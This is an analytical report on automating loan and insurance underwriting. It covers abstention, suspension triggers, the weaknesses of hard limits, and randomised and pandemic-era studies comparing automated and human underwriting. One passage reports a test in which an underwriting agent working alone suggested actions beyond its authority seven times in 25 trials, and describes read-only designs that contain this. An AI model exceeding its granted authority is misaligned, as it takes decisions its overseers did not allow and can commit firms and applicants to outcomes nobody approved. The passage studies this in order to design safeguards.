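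A lender can use an isolation forest to measure how unfamiliar an application is. The method splits the data repeatedly at random and records how soon each case ends up alone, which happens earlier for unusual cases. Kozodoi and colleagues used it to discard the refused applicants least like past borrowers before estimating how the rest would have repaid, because a model's predictions become less reliable as applicants differ more from those it was trained on. A lender could run the same test on each new application.

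Missing information is another reason to abstain. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues created 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance for *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026). In 127 of them, a decisive fact was missing and the program could not find it. A single language model handled 57% of these correctly. A three-stage system with a separate step for finding gaps handled 84% correctly, leaving 20 with the wrong outcome. The system was slightly worse than the single model at spotting simple rule violations (82% against 84%). Richardson and colleagues treat the boundary between deciding and referring as a policy choice that depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

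A lender with no underwriters cannot refer uncertain cases for manual review. It can only refuse the applicant, or ask for more documents and run the model again. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that people from under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions, so referral sends more of them to slower and less consistent manual review. A lender that refuses uncertain cases instead could deny loans to more people from these groups, who would otherwise have faced a longer wait.

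### Automatic suspension

A suspension trigger stops all automated approvals when a measurement passes a threshold. If a lender usually approves 400 of 1,000 applications a day, it might suspend the system once the day's approvals reach 450. If every application had the same 40% chance of approval, luck alone would produce that many approvals less than once in 1,000 days. Real applicants vary with the day of the week and the lender's advertising, so a practical threshold would need to be higher. For the fault that doubled approvals, the trigger would stop that day's lending at $6.75 million instead of letting it reach $12 million.

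A trigger based on changes in the applicants can give a false alarm. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 and used the population stability index to measure how far later borrowers differed. The index compares the share of people in each range of a variable at two times, and zero means no change. The index for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. A lender that suspended its system at 0.25 would have stopped lending, yet the model ranked borrowers about equally well in both years, with an AUC of 0.71.

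Sudden faults are easier to catch than gradual ones. If approvals rise by only two a day, a trigger that compares today with yesterday will never fire, so the lender should compare each day with a fixed reference period. The lender must also decide in advance who may restart the system, since an automatic restart could resume the fault.

### How hard limits fail

A limit on debt-to-income ratio applies to the recorded ratio, so an applicant who exceeds the limit can still pass if the record is wrong.

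| What the system records | Monthly debts | Monthly income | DTI | Result at a 43% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | $2,300 | $5,000 | 46% | Refuse |
| Income overstated by $500 | $2,300 | $5,500 | 41.8% | Pass |
| A $200 payment left out | $2,100 | $5,000 | 42% | Pass |

Overstating income by $349 a month, or 7%, would be enough. Lenders usually guard against this by verifying income against payslips, tax returns or bank deposits. Verification leaves some error, but the lender can allow for it. If verified incomes are never more than 5% too high, a borrower with a recorded DTI of 43% has a true DTI of at most 43% × 1.05, or about 45.2%. To keep the true figure below 43%, the lender would have to set its limit just under 41%.

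Singh and Bhowmick acknowledge the same weakness in their prototype, where a hard stop can go wrong only if a field is extracted incorrectly. The driver rule used the number of violations that a language model had extracted from the application rather than an official driving record, and the prototype's external lookups returned made-up data anyway.

A hard limit also covers only the risk it measures. At a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of 43%, a borrower earning $2,500 a month has $1,425 left after debt payments, before tax and living costs, while a borrower earning $12,000 has $6,840. The lender can also require a minimum amount left over, and add a loan-to-value limit if there is collateral. With each added limit, the lender covers one more risk but also refuses some more applicants. These limits still won't identify a borrower who is about to lose their job.

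A hard limit will refuse some good applicants who fall just past it. Under a 43% DTI limit, an applicant with a monthly income of $5,000 has a DTI of 42.9% with monthly debts of $2,145 and 43.1% with debts of $2,155, so $10 a month separates a possible approval from a certain refusal. Cases near a boundary are also harder to decide correctly. In tests by de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, accuracy with the coded controls fell from 91% to 64% when the researchers moved many cases close to the gates' thresholds. Even a rule that treats everyone identically can cause unfair refusals, and lenders need data to find out how many good borrowers a DTI limit turns away.

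Software can enforce a hard limit and still offer a smaller loan to an applicant who would exceed it. For example, the applicant with $2,300 in monthly debt payments may already owe $1,900, with the new loan adding the other $400. The limit allows $2,150, so the system could offer a loan with a monthly payment of $250 instead of refusing.

Limits can also become outdated. After ten years of 3% inflation, a $25,000 maximum loan buys what about $18,600 bought when the lender set the limit. Someone has to check that a fixed rule still makes sense, whether or not supervisors count it as a model, so each limit needs an owner and a review date. If the date passes without a review, the system should alert the owner and keep the old limit in force, because letting it expire would remove the lender's protection.

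Keeping the rules current can take a lot of work. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) used a language model to turn Erste Bank's corporate lending policy into rules. The policy has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes, and refers to 38 other documents. Over five runs, the model produced 34 to 36 rules each time. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical, and the other four appeared in only some. Voboril then saved one set to reuse until the policy changed, which also let experts inspect it. A lender that wants hard limits has to do something similar, because a rule that appears in only some runs can't be guaranteed to apply to every application.

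Finally, changing one limit can cause refusals under another. A $15,000 loan repaid over 60 months costs $250 a month, ignoring interest. For someone with a monthly income of $5,000 and $1,900 of other monthly payments, that gives a DTI of 43%, which passes. If the lender then caps loan terms at 36 months to reduce its risk, the payment rises to about $417 and the DTI to 46.3%, so the application is refused. Lenders can find such effects before changing a rule by running the full set of rules on past applications and counting how many people each rule refuses, alone and in combination with others.

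Erste Bank's policy also lists 16 exceptions that staff may use if they document them, so not all of its rules are hard limits. Voboril's prototype checked 36 rules on each of 11 real applications. It found 11 of the 13 exceptions already on record and some that reviewers had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. It missed one exception because the application listed conditions from a previous loan and the model could not tell which loan they applied to, whereas a person can ask the account manager. A lender with nobody to grant exceptions would have to write each one as another rule, which would need its own threshold and could fail in its own ways.

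### Agents that can recommend but not decide

Some 2026 designs use AI agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps and can look up records as they work. These designs separate analysis from the authority to act. In Roy and Singh (2026), *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, one agent drafts a recommendation, a second looks for errors in it, and a human underwriter makes the binding decision. The agents can read data but not change it, and the form they fill in has no field that could commit the insurer to a policy.

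Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 curated cases. Adding the critic raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. On 20 applications from unfamiliar lines of business, the first agent deferred to a person in four cases when working alone and in all 20 with the critic. In 25 tests of its authority, the first agent alone suggested actions beyond its powers seven times, and the pair never did.

Leaving out the field needed to bind the insurer is better protection than the critic, because the system then has no way to carry out a suggestion to bind, however often one is made. A clean test record gives less assurance, because a model and critic that together overstepped in 11% of cases would still pass 25 tests in a row about one time in twenty. Roy and Singh expect real submissions to be messier than their cases, so they treat their results as an upper bound on performance in live use.

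Tiwari's CredWise applies the same separation to lending by keeping the model's score, the relevant policy text and the results of read-only database queries apart, so that a human reviewer can tell where each piece of evidence came from. In small tests, the system sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component and answered all six database questions correctly, but Tiwari checked the complete output for only one applicant. In Singh and Bhowmick's prototype, a hard stop sends the application to a person with a recommendation to decline, while applications that pass every check with enough confidence go through automatically.

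All three designs keep a person for at least the difficult cases, so their results can't show how well the separation would work without one. If a lender removed the underwriter, the natural replacement would be fixed code that releases an agent's proposed approval only if it passes every hard limit. The lender would then have the guarantees described above, with their gaps, and no one to notice an application that passes every limit but makes no sense.

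### Safe steps with no point of recovery

Another objection is that steps that might each be safe to automate on their own can be unsafe when combined. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a loan process with five steps: digitising documents, verifying identity, fetching the credit report, scoring the application and generating an offer. Automated together, these steps form a chain in which nobody can catch and repair a mistake. The paper calls the accumulated risk "automation debt".

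An error can pass through every step if the first one misreads a payslip and records an income of $5,000 as $5,500. The identity check and the credit report are both correct. The scoring step uses the wrong income, calculates a DTI of 41.8% and approves the loan, and the last step sends the offer. These four steps work as designed, but nothing in them triggers a second check of the payslip. Even if each of the five steps were right 99% of the time, with independent errors, about 49 of every 1,000 applications would contain at least one mistake.

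Rodríguez Arias and colleagues measure automation debt as the share of a process's working time spent on automated steps. They issue a warning when that share reaches 80%, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one step. In their example, a fully automated process has a debt of 100%, which triggers the warning. If regulation requires a person to supervise the scoring step, the debt falls to 80% and the exception removes the warning.

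That exception seems too generous because a legally required reviewer cancels the warning even if they approve everything. It also seems too strict because a careful underwriter whom the lender employs by choice does not cancel it if the figure is still 80%. The researchers set their thresholds by agreement within the Santander lab and applied them to stylised examples. They have begun comparing the method with past automation decisions but have no results yet.

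The argument doesn't prove that recovery from an error must depend on a person. A lender could hold each loan for a day while a separate program compares the recorded income with the applicant's bank deposits. The lender could also show the applicant the figures it used before paying out. Either check might catch the misread payslip. But the program would catch only the kinds of mismatch its developers had anticipated, and an applicant whose income was recorded as $500 too high has little reason to complain.

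## Randomised experiments with and without human judgement

Hard limits and checking programs can do part of an underwriter's job, but a lender may or may not be better off without underwriters. Randomised experiments can test this by randomly choosing which applications or lenders get human judgement, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Comparing automated lenders with traditional ones can't settle the question, because the two kinds of firm attract different customers.

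Researchers have run a few randomised experiments at working lenders to compare decisions made with and without human judgement. In the largest, a machine did better than the underwriters it replaced, but in the others, people improved on a machine's recommendations.

### A car lender that assigned applications by chance

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. Lenders compete for these loans in auctions, so after approving an application the firm still has to win the loan with a good enough bid. In 2013 the firm launched a system that made lending decisions without an underwriter, and randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the system or to an underwriter.

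The firm assigned about 2 million applications this way, which resulted in about 140,000 loans, according to slides that Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The abstract of the 2020 working paper incorrectly calls these loans "applications".

The machine was fairly simple. It put the borrower's risk factors into an equation with weights from a regression, as described in the online appendix to *Rise of the Machines*. The underwriters also considered risk factors, but they followed written guidelines for sorting borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

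The researchers calculated the return on each loan by discounting everything the lender received to its value at the start, subtracting what the lender had paid for the loan, and dividing the result by the amount paid. Human-underwritten loans returned 26.4%, and machine-underwritten loans returned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. Machine-underwritten loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, a 6.8% reduction from about 23.5%, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. Allowing for chance, the true difference in default rates is probably between 0.8 and 2.4 points.

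About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated their profit with a model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The conclusion doesn't depend on those estimates, because the gap was 2.8 points among loans that had finished and 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 whose full original term had passed.

### Where the machine's advantage came from

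Machine-underwritten loans were more profitable in every part of the market, with the largest gap among borrowers with low credit scores and high debt-to-income ratios. Jansen and colleagues split borrowers into thirds on each measure, and the table shows the extra profit on machine-underwritten loans for each third, in percentage points.

| | Lowest third of credit scores | Middle third | Highest third |
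|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of DTIs | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |
| Middle third of DTIs | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Highest third of DTIs | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |

According to the paper's abstract, people and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. This seems to understate the difference, since the machine still earned 2.64 points more on borrowers with the best scores and lowest DTIs.

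One explanation is that some loans are hard to judge. The researchers measured a loan's complexity by the likely error in predicting default for that kind of loan. The machine's profit advantage grew with complexity, even after adjusting for the likelihood of default. A person may struggle to weigh a low score, an old bankruptcy and a large deposit against one another, while an equation applies the same weights every time. The underwriters' interest rates also strayed further from what the borrower's characteristics predicted. Their loans did worse, so it's hard to believe that these differences reflected useful private knowledge, though in principle they could.

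The other explanation is a conflict of interest. The underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed, according to Indarte (2021), an economist who discussed the paper at a conference. An underwriter therefore gained from winning auctions, and a low interest rate helps to win them.

The best evidence for this comes from one of the lender's rules. High-risk borrowers with a loan-to-value ratio above 125% needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. On a car worth $16,000, that meant any loan over $20,000. Human-underwritten loans bunched just below 125%, and the borrowers there had weaker credit scores, higher debt-to-income ratios and more past bankruptcies than the underwriters' other borrowers with similar loan-to-value ratios. The underwriters also undercut the machine's interest rates by an extra 0.27 percentage points there.

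Human-underwritten loans just below 125% were 6.5 points more likely to default within three years than other human-underwritten loans with nearby ratios. Machine-underwritten loans showed no such increase, and the machine's profit advantage just below 125% was 7.5 points. A check found no sign that underwriters had overstated the cars' values to get loans under the limit. They could follow the rule and still bid too low for risky borrowers who just qualified.

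Part of the problem may lie in the tiers. If this lender's lowest-rate tier includes loan-to-value ratios up to 125% and a rival's stops at 120%, this lender will undercut the rival and win a borrower at 124%. Over thousands of auctions, this would leave it with too many of the riskiest borrowers in each tier, even if every underwriter were honest and careful. An equation that raises the rate gradually would largely avoid this. The experiment therefore compared people using coarse tiers with a machine using a finer formula. It did not include a group of underwriters who could see the formula's output, which might have closed some of the gap.

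Indarte also pointed out that the two explanations are hard to separate, because complex loans may be easier for an underwriter to manipulate. She suggested testing whether the bunching below 125% was worse among complex loans. The answer matters to a lender deciding whether to keep its underwriters, because the lender can change how it pays them but can't do much about how many numbers a person can weigh at once.

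### Limits of the car-loan experiment

The lender randomised 2 million applications, but only about 7% became loans with a profit or a default to measure. The borrowers in the two groups of loans may differ, since the underwriters and the machine each chose whom to approve and what to bid. That difference is partly what the experiment is meant to test, because underwriting consists of choosing borrowers. A lender could also raise its profit per loan by making very few loans, but that doesn't seem to have happened here, since the machine accounted for about 49% of the loans in a subsample of 122,246. Indarte would still have liked to see data on rejected applicants, to confirm that the two groups of applications started out alike.

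The evidence on fairness is thin. Jansen and colleagues compared dealerships in neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups, and found little difference in the machine's share of loans or in its profit advantage. But a dealership's neighbourhood doesn't reliably indicate a buyer's race, and the comparison left out everyone who didn't get a loan.

The 2021 slides describe the machine's side of the experiment as "full automation" that replaced underwriters in making lending decisions. No group had an underwriter who could reverse the machine's decision. The experiment therefore showed that this machine alone beat these underwriters alone, but it didn't test whether the machine would have done better still with someone to correct it. Indarte listed the right amount of "managerial override" among the questions for future work.

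### A slider for adjusting the machine's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) came closer to that question in *Machine plus man*. The lenders they studied were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later, normally without interest. All of them used Credit2B, whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to pay on time. Credit2B then recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should let that customer owe. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, according to the paper's October 2019 version, *Machine + Man*, which is also the source of the figures below.

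On November 30, 2018, a randomly chosen half of the 428 lenders got a slider on their screens, set to the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment. If the model recommended a line of $90,000, for example, a lender with the slider might cut it to $60,000 after hearing that the customer had lost its largest client, or raise it to $120,000 after learning of a big new contract.

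The experiment compared more discretion with less, and neither group was fully automated. Even lenders without the slider could depart from the model's recommendation. Before the experiment, the amount a customer owed already differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average. But many lenders needed the service's report to get a loan approved, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from its recommendation. The slider made disagreement easier by letting lenders change the figure on the report itself. After it was introduced, the average difference from the recommendation grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders that had the slider than among those that didn't.

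The lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, with no detectable change in their total lending. They moved credit away from the customers the model considered safest and towards some with lower scores. Late payments fell by 13% more in the following two months than among lenders without the slider, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. If the model had been right about those customers, late payments should have increased. Sales orders grew by 68% more with the slider, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be as low as 4%.

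Discretion helped mainly with private companies that had no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. Few outsiders know much about such firms, so a supplier that talks to them regularly can easily have information the model lacks. For listed companies and for private companies on social media, lenders with the slider did no better than the others on late payment. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, late payments seem to have increased, though the evidence for this is weaker. These suppliers may have accepted slower payment in return for more orders, which can make sense when they earn a margin on the goods.

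Costello and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They had only two months of outcomes. Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so they had to infer its use from how much each lender lent. They hadn't registered in advance which types of customer they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. However, an automated search for the customers whose credit lines moved most picked out a similar group. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

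A more basic doubt is whether private information explains the improvement at all. In *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland (2021) noted that the extra adjustments were concentrated on newer customers, whom the lenders had known for the least time. In the 2019 figures, the difference from the recommendation grew by 23 points for newer customers and 9 points for older ones. Costello and colleagues had thought that lenders might investigate new customers thoroughly at the start, when the model has little history to work with. Sutherland considered another possibility, that the slider worked by drawing attention to credit lines. It arrived with an email, a webinar and a banner on the lender's home page, any of which could have prompted people to look again at their accounts. If so, a lender might get some of the benefit by asking its staff to review credit lines more often.

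### Disagreeing with an algorithm at the right time

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. Lu works at Arizona State University, which publicised the results in the ASU News article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The "Arizona State experiment" is this same study, so it should count only once.

The experiment had four conditions, which differed in whether the human evaluators saw limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons for its recommendation. People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the conditions.

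Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Showing the evaluators its reasons didn't lead to many more overrides, but the overrides were better chosen. The most useful cue was a recommendation that seemed to conflict with the reasons given for it, such as a refusal that listed a long record of repaid loans among its main reasons.

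Neither the abstract nor the interview gives the size of the gains in accuracy or fairness, but a made-up example shows why it matters which decisions an evaluator overrides. Suppose an algorithm decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. An evaluator who overrides 50 of its decisions at random will, on average, correct 5 mistakes and create 45, leaving 860 correct decisions. If 35 of the 50 overridden decisions were wrong, the total rises to 920. When all mistakes are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them correct a mistake.

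In lending, wrongly approving an applicant and wrongly refusing one usually don't cost the same. If a default loses $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, approving someone the algorithm refused (a low-side override) pays off only if the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%. Refusing someone it approved (a high-side override) pays off if the chance of default is above 1/6, or about 17%. An evaluator therefore needs much stronger evidence to approve a refused applicant than to refuse an approved one, at least if the lender cares only about profit.

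Lu used "fairer" to mean fewer refusals of people who would have repaid, without a significant rise in bad approvals. This benefits those applicants, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes fell evenly on different groups, since a lender could halve its wrongful refusals by correcting only those of men. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports on gender directly, using a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations made more accurate decisions and showed less gender bias. The two papers share two authors and a similar design, so their agreement is weaker support than a replication by another team would be.

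### Replacing people and adding their judgement

These results don't conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, separates automation, which replaces people, from augmentation, which supports them. The car lender automated, whereas Credit2B's lenders were already using an algorithm and the slider gave them more room to depart from it. Costello and colleagues said explicitly that they weren't testing whether machines outperform people.

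Underwriters who are less accurate than a machine overall can still improve its decisions. In the made-up example, suppose underwriters alone would get 850 of the 1,000 applications right, the machine alone gets 900, and the two together get 920. To produce that gain, the underwriters must be right about some of the machine's 100 mistakes and know roughly when to trust their own judgement, which matters much more than their average accuracy.

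They also need information the machine lacks. A supplier deals with the same customer every month and hears about late deliveries, new contracts and family quarrels. A car underwriter sees an application for a single purchase, and the machine may already have most of the relevant information. Indarte wondered whether the machine would do as well in small-business lending, where more of the useful information is hard to quantify.

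Incentives differed too, but in both experiments the people judging credit had a reason to want the business. The car underwriters did worst when they bid low to win risky borrowers, and the suppliers' judgement was least reliable for customers whom other suppliers were also trying to win. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found, in the non-randomised study *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, that loan officers add less to an AI's recommendations where these conflicts of interest are greater. A lender that lets staff override a model would therefore be wise not to pay them by the loan.

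### Learning, shocks and the missing comparison

None of these experiments measured what a lender learns from overrides over several years. The slider study ended after two months, and Credit2B discarded the slider's movements, so nobody could have used them to improve the model. The car lender kept its underwriters, so it could still compare repayment on loans that people had approved with repayment on loans that the machine had approved. A lender that dismissed its underwriters would lose that comparison, and the 10.2% gain doesn't account for any harm from losing it.

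The experiments also took place in fairly ordinary conditions. The slider data run from October 2018 to February 2019, and the car lender's main results had already appeared in the 2020 working paper, so the pandemic can have had little influence on either. Researchers such as Khoei (2026) have had to rely on the pandemic as a natural test of how automated and human underwriting cope with a sudden change. None of the experiments randomised a hard limit, an audit or a re-testing schedule, or involved an insurer.

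The most useful missing experiment would compare a machine that nobody can override with the same machine when staff can override a few of its decisions, and follow the loans until they are repaid or default. It would have to be very large. If staff override 4% of decisions and cut the default rate in those cases by 10 percentage points, the overall default rate falls by only 0.4 points. With a default rate of around 20%, a lender would need about 157,000 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each group would then have more loans than the car lender's experiment produced in total.

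## Automated and human underwriting when conditions change

Drift is a change in applicants or in the economy that makes a model's past data a poor guide. The randomised experiments offer little evidence about drift because they took place in fairly ordinary times. The pandemic was an extreme case, and lenders had no data on loans from a similar period. In the spring of 2020, many borrowers lost income within weeks, while government payments and payment holidays kept credit scores artificially high.

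Newer modelling methods do not remove the problem. Economists Tom Mayock of the University of North Carolina Charlotte and Hua Kiefer of the FDIC examined both traditional statistical models and machine learning. Their results imply that unstable models are a risk for any lender that relies heavily on either kind of model, according to Reg Report's *Paper implies 'significant source of risk' for lenders (especially fintechs)* (2020).

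### Comparing borrowers on either side of a credit score

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied 4.45 million new-car loans that American lenders made between 2018 and 2022. The lenders had turned these loans into securities, so US rules required them to report each loan and whether an automated system or a person underwrote it. Some lenders, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, automated almost all their underwriting. Others, such as the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, approved or refused the clear cases automatically and sent the rest to a credit analyst.

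Analysts get the harder cases, so their loans might default more often even if their judgement is better. To account for this, Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation suddenly rises. At Nissan, the automated share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. A borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719, but has a better chance of an automated decision.

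The method divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation. Suppose the system approves 300 of the 1,000 loans just below a threshold and 400 of the 1,000 just above it. If 20 borrowers default below the threshold and 25 above it, the 100 extra automated loans come with 5 extra defaults, so automation appears to raise the default rate by 5 percentage points for the borrowers it newly covers. Khoei made this comparison for 179,968 loans within 20 points of a threshold, from before and after the pandemic began. The table shows the results in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change.

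| Default within | Automated minus human, before | Change after the pandemic began | Plausible range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 3.6 | −1 to 8 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 9.1 | 1 to 17 |
| 36 months | 1.6 | 14.3 | 2 to 26 |

Before the pandemic there was no clear difference between automated and human underwriting, but the 36-month estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equally good. It is consistent with automated loans defaulting anywhere from 11 points less often to 15 points more often. Afterwards automated loans did worse, with reasonably strong evidence at 24 and 36 months but weak evidence at 12. The gap narrowed when Khoei extended the analysis to three years after the pandemic began, probably because lenders had by then updated their models with newer loans.

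### The size of the effect

These estimates are surprisingly large given how few borrowers near the thresholds defaulted. Khoei's summary figures imply that about 2.1% of the earlier loans and 0.6% of the later ones defaulted within 24 months. Automated systems approved about 41% of the later loans. Even if all the later defaults had been on automated loans, fewer than 2% of automated loans would have defaulted, so as a group they cannot have defaulted 9.1 percentage points more often than the others.

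The 9.1-point effect applies only to borrowers whose underwriting method depended on which side of the threshold they fell. After the pandemic began, they made up about 6 in every 100 borrowers, after adjusting for the general rise in automation with credit score. Raising their default rate by 9.1 points adds about half a default per 100 loans, nearly the default rate of the whole group. That is possible, but the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

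The result also covers only two lenders, three credit scores, new cars and a single shock. It comes from a job-market paper, which a new researcher presents when applying for academic posts.

### How loan terms changed

Khoei also found that after the pandemic began, automated loans near the thresholds became larger than human-underwritten ones, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. They may also have had longer terms, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Borrower characteristics, such as income, did not change detectably.

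Khoei's interpretation is that the underwriters became more cautious and approved smaller loans, while the models did not adjust. On this account, the underwriters knew that payment holidays had inflated credit scores and could guess which industries were about to lay people off. This is plausible, but the data include only the terms of each loan, not the underwriter's reasons. The estimates are also too large to take literally. The loan-to-value ratio of automated loans rose by 57 percentage points relative to other loans, which would be about $17,000 on a $30,000 car.

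Larger loans, rather than automation, could have caused the extra defaults if Nissan began offering more generous loans to everyone with a score above 720, whether or not the underwriting was automated. Khoei found no jump in loan terms at the thresholds before the pandemic, but Nissan could have changed its offers later. Interest rates on automated loans also seem to have risen, and higher payments may have caused some of the defaults.

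### Fully automated lenders against mixed ones

The second comparison covers whole lenders, so it includes riskier borrowers. After the pandemic began, default rates at fully automated lenders rose relative to those at mixed lenders by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. Interest rates at fully automated lenders rose by 0.4 points relative to those at mixed lenders.

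Borrowers with below-median credit scores accounted for most of this. Their 12-month default rate rose by 2.6 points more than that of borrowers with better scores, for whom Khoei found no clear change. The extra increase was 0.8 points for borrowers with below-median incomes and 0.5 points for those with above-median loan-to-value ratios. Fully automated lenders also raised interest rates more for borrowers with low incomes or low scores.

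A relative rise does not mean that fully automated lenders' loans got worse. Before the pandemic, 1.3% of their loans defaulted within 24 months, against 5.2% at mixed lenders, which had riskier customers. If these rates had then fallen to 1.0% and 3.0%, the calculation would give a relative rise of 1.9 points, the same as Khoei's estimate, even though both groups had improved. Adjusting for credit score and income, as Khoei did, should remove some of this problem. But mixed lenders had much more room for improvement, and default rates in the full sample seem to have fallen.

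### Too few underwriters to fall back on

A mixed lender that distrusts its model can send more applications to human underwriters if it has enough of them, but a fully automated lender has none. Khoei reports that lenders moved only 2.6 percentage points of their loans from automated to manual underwriting. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to hire and train. Mixed lenders had underwritten about 24% of their loans manually before the pandemic, so the shift meant roughly 11% more manual work. Reviewing half of their loans manually would have required about twice as many underwriters.

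The evidence for staff shortages is indirect, since Khoei had no data on workloads and relied on industry reports and earlier research into mortgage lenders. Even the small shift is uncertain, because the regression table labels the 2.6-point fall as a change at fully automated lenders relative to mixed ones. Fully automated lenders could hardly have become less automated, so if the label is right, mixed lenders used slightly more automation than before. Near the Nissan and Volkswagen thresholds, the automated share rose from about 28% to 41%. Whether or not the label is right, lenders did not send many extra applications to people.

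### Online lenders that carried on and then stopped

*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) uses data from a website that passes each small-business loan application to several online lenders. In March 2020, during the first weeks of the shock, applications more than doubled compared with March 2019, and applicants looked safer on paper, with an average credit score of 671 rather than 652. Yet the chance of getting at least one offer fell from 48% to 14% during the month.

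The lenders first kept their terms unchanged, then cut their lending. Ben-David and colleagues found almost no change in the interest rate, length or size of the loans on offer until the last week of March, and even then interest rates rose by only about 4 percentage points from an average above 80%. A typical lender kept making offers as often as it had in February, then suddenly made almost none. Lenders were somewhat more cautious towards some applicants, particularly restaurants, whose chance of an offer fell by about 18 percentage points more than otherwise expected. But the chance of an offer fell by about the same proportion for applicants who would normally have had a good chance as for those who would not.

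The same researchers have given two explanations for the sudden stop. In the 2022 revision of the working paper, they argued that the lenders had mostly run short of money. Online lenders have no deposits and depend on investors and credit lines, which can be withdrawn when borrowers miss payments. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) instead emphasise model risk. On this account, the lenders relied on their models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then halted.

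The earlier paper contains good evidence for the first explanation. The lenders with the riskiest customers generally stopped first, and more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants the riskier ones had turned down. If distrust of the models had been the main reason, one might expect the cautious lenders to have stopped first. One large lender, Kabbage, said it was conserving cash. But lenders stop lending both when they run out of money and when they no longer trust their models, so the data can't show how much each reason contributed.

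The halts show that "fully automated" describes individual decisions, not the whole business. No underwriter reviewed each application, but managers could still turn the system off. Banks, whose staff often know their borrowers, seem to have kept lending to small businesses, though they also had deposits to lend. The study has no repayment data on loans made in March, so it can't show whether the lenders that stopped avoided losses.

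### A lender that brought back its loan officers

A new law can also change conditions. The small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied in China used loan officers until 2020 and was fully automated from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge the riskiest borrowers enough to cover their defaults. Competition was also pushing it towards customers about whom it had less standard data. The lender brought back loan officers, who now interview each applicant online for about half an hour and make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

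Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them, so most were low-side overrides. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan. The researchers estimated that following the AI would have produced 12,109 yuan, about 8% less. However, the officers' decisions reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

Officers added more when they used information that the model lacked, such as a credible promise of help from the borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. Loans with notes about family support earned about 0.5 percentage points more, relative to the AI's estimated profit, than other loans. The officers' contribution was 1 percentage point lower when they came from the same province as the borrower, and 0.7 points lower when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The company encouraged this competition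 by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen.

In July 2024 the company began to base officers' pay equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. Notes about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and the effect of shared origins weakened. But the effect of falling behind colleagues grew stronger, and officers did worse than before in busy hours and on cases where the AI had an advantage.

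The estimated gain of 1,044 yuan per loan is less certain than these comparisons. The officers approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, at lower interest rates, and much of their extra profit came from lending more. To estimate the AI's profit, the researchers assumed that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under either decision. If the AI rightly refused someone who later defaulted, the calculation still counts part of the loss against it. Few borrowers failed to repay their principal, partly because the company pursued debts aggressively, even contacting borrowers' relatives. Larger loans might be less profitable for a lender with weaker debt collection.

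### Upstart's reaction to economic signals

Upstart runs an American lending marketplace that more than 100 banks and credit unions use. According to Upstart (2026), more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by the company. Its models also adjust to economic data as conditions change, unlike a scorecard that stays the same until someone rebuilds it.

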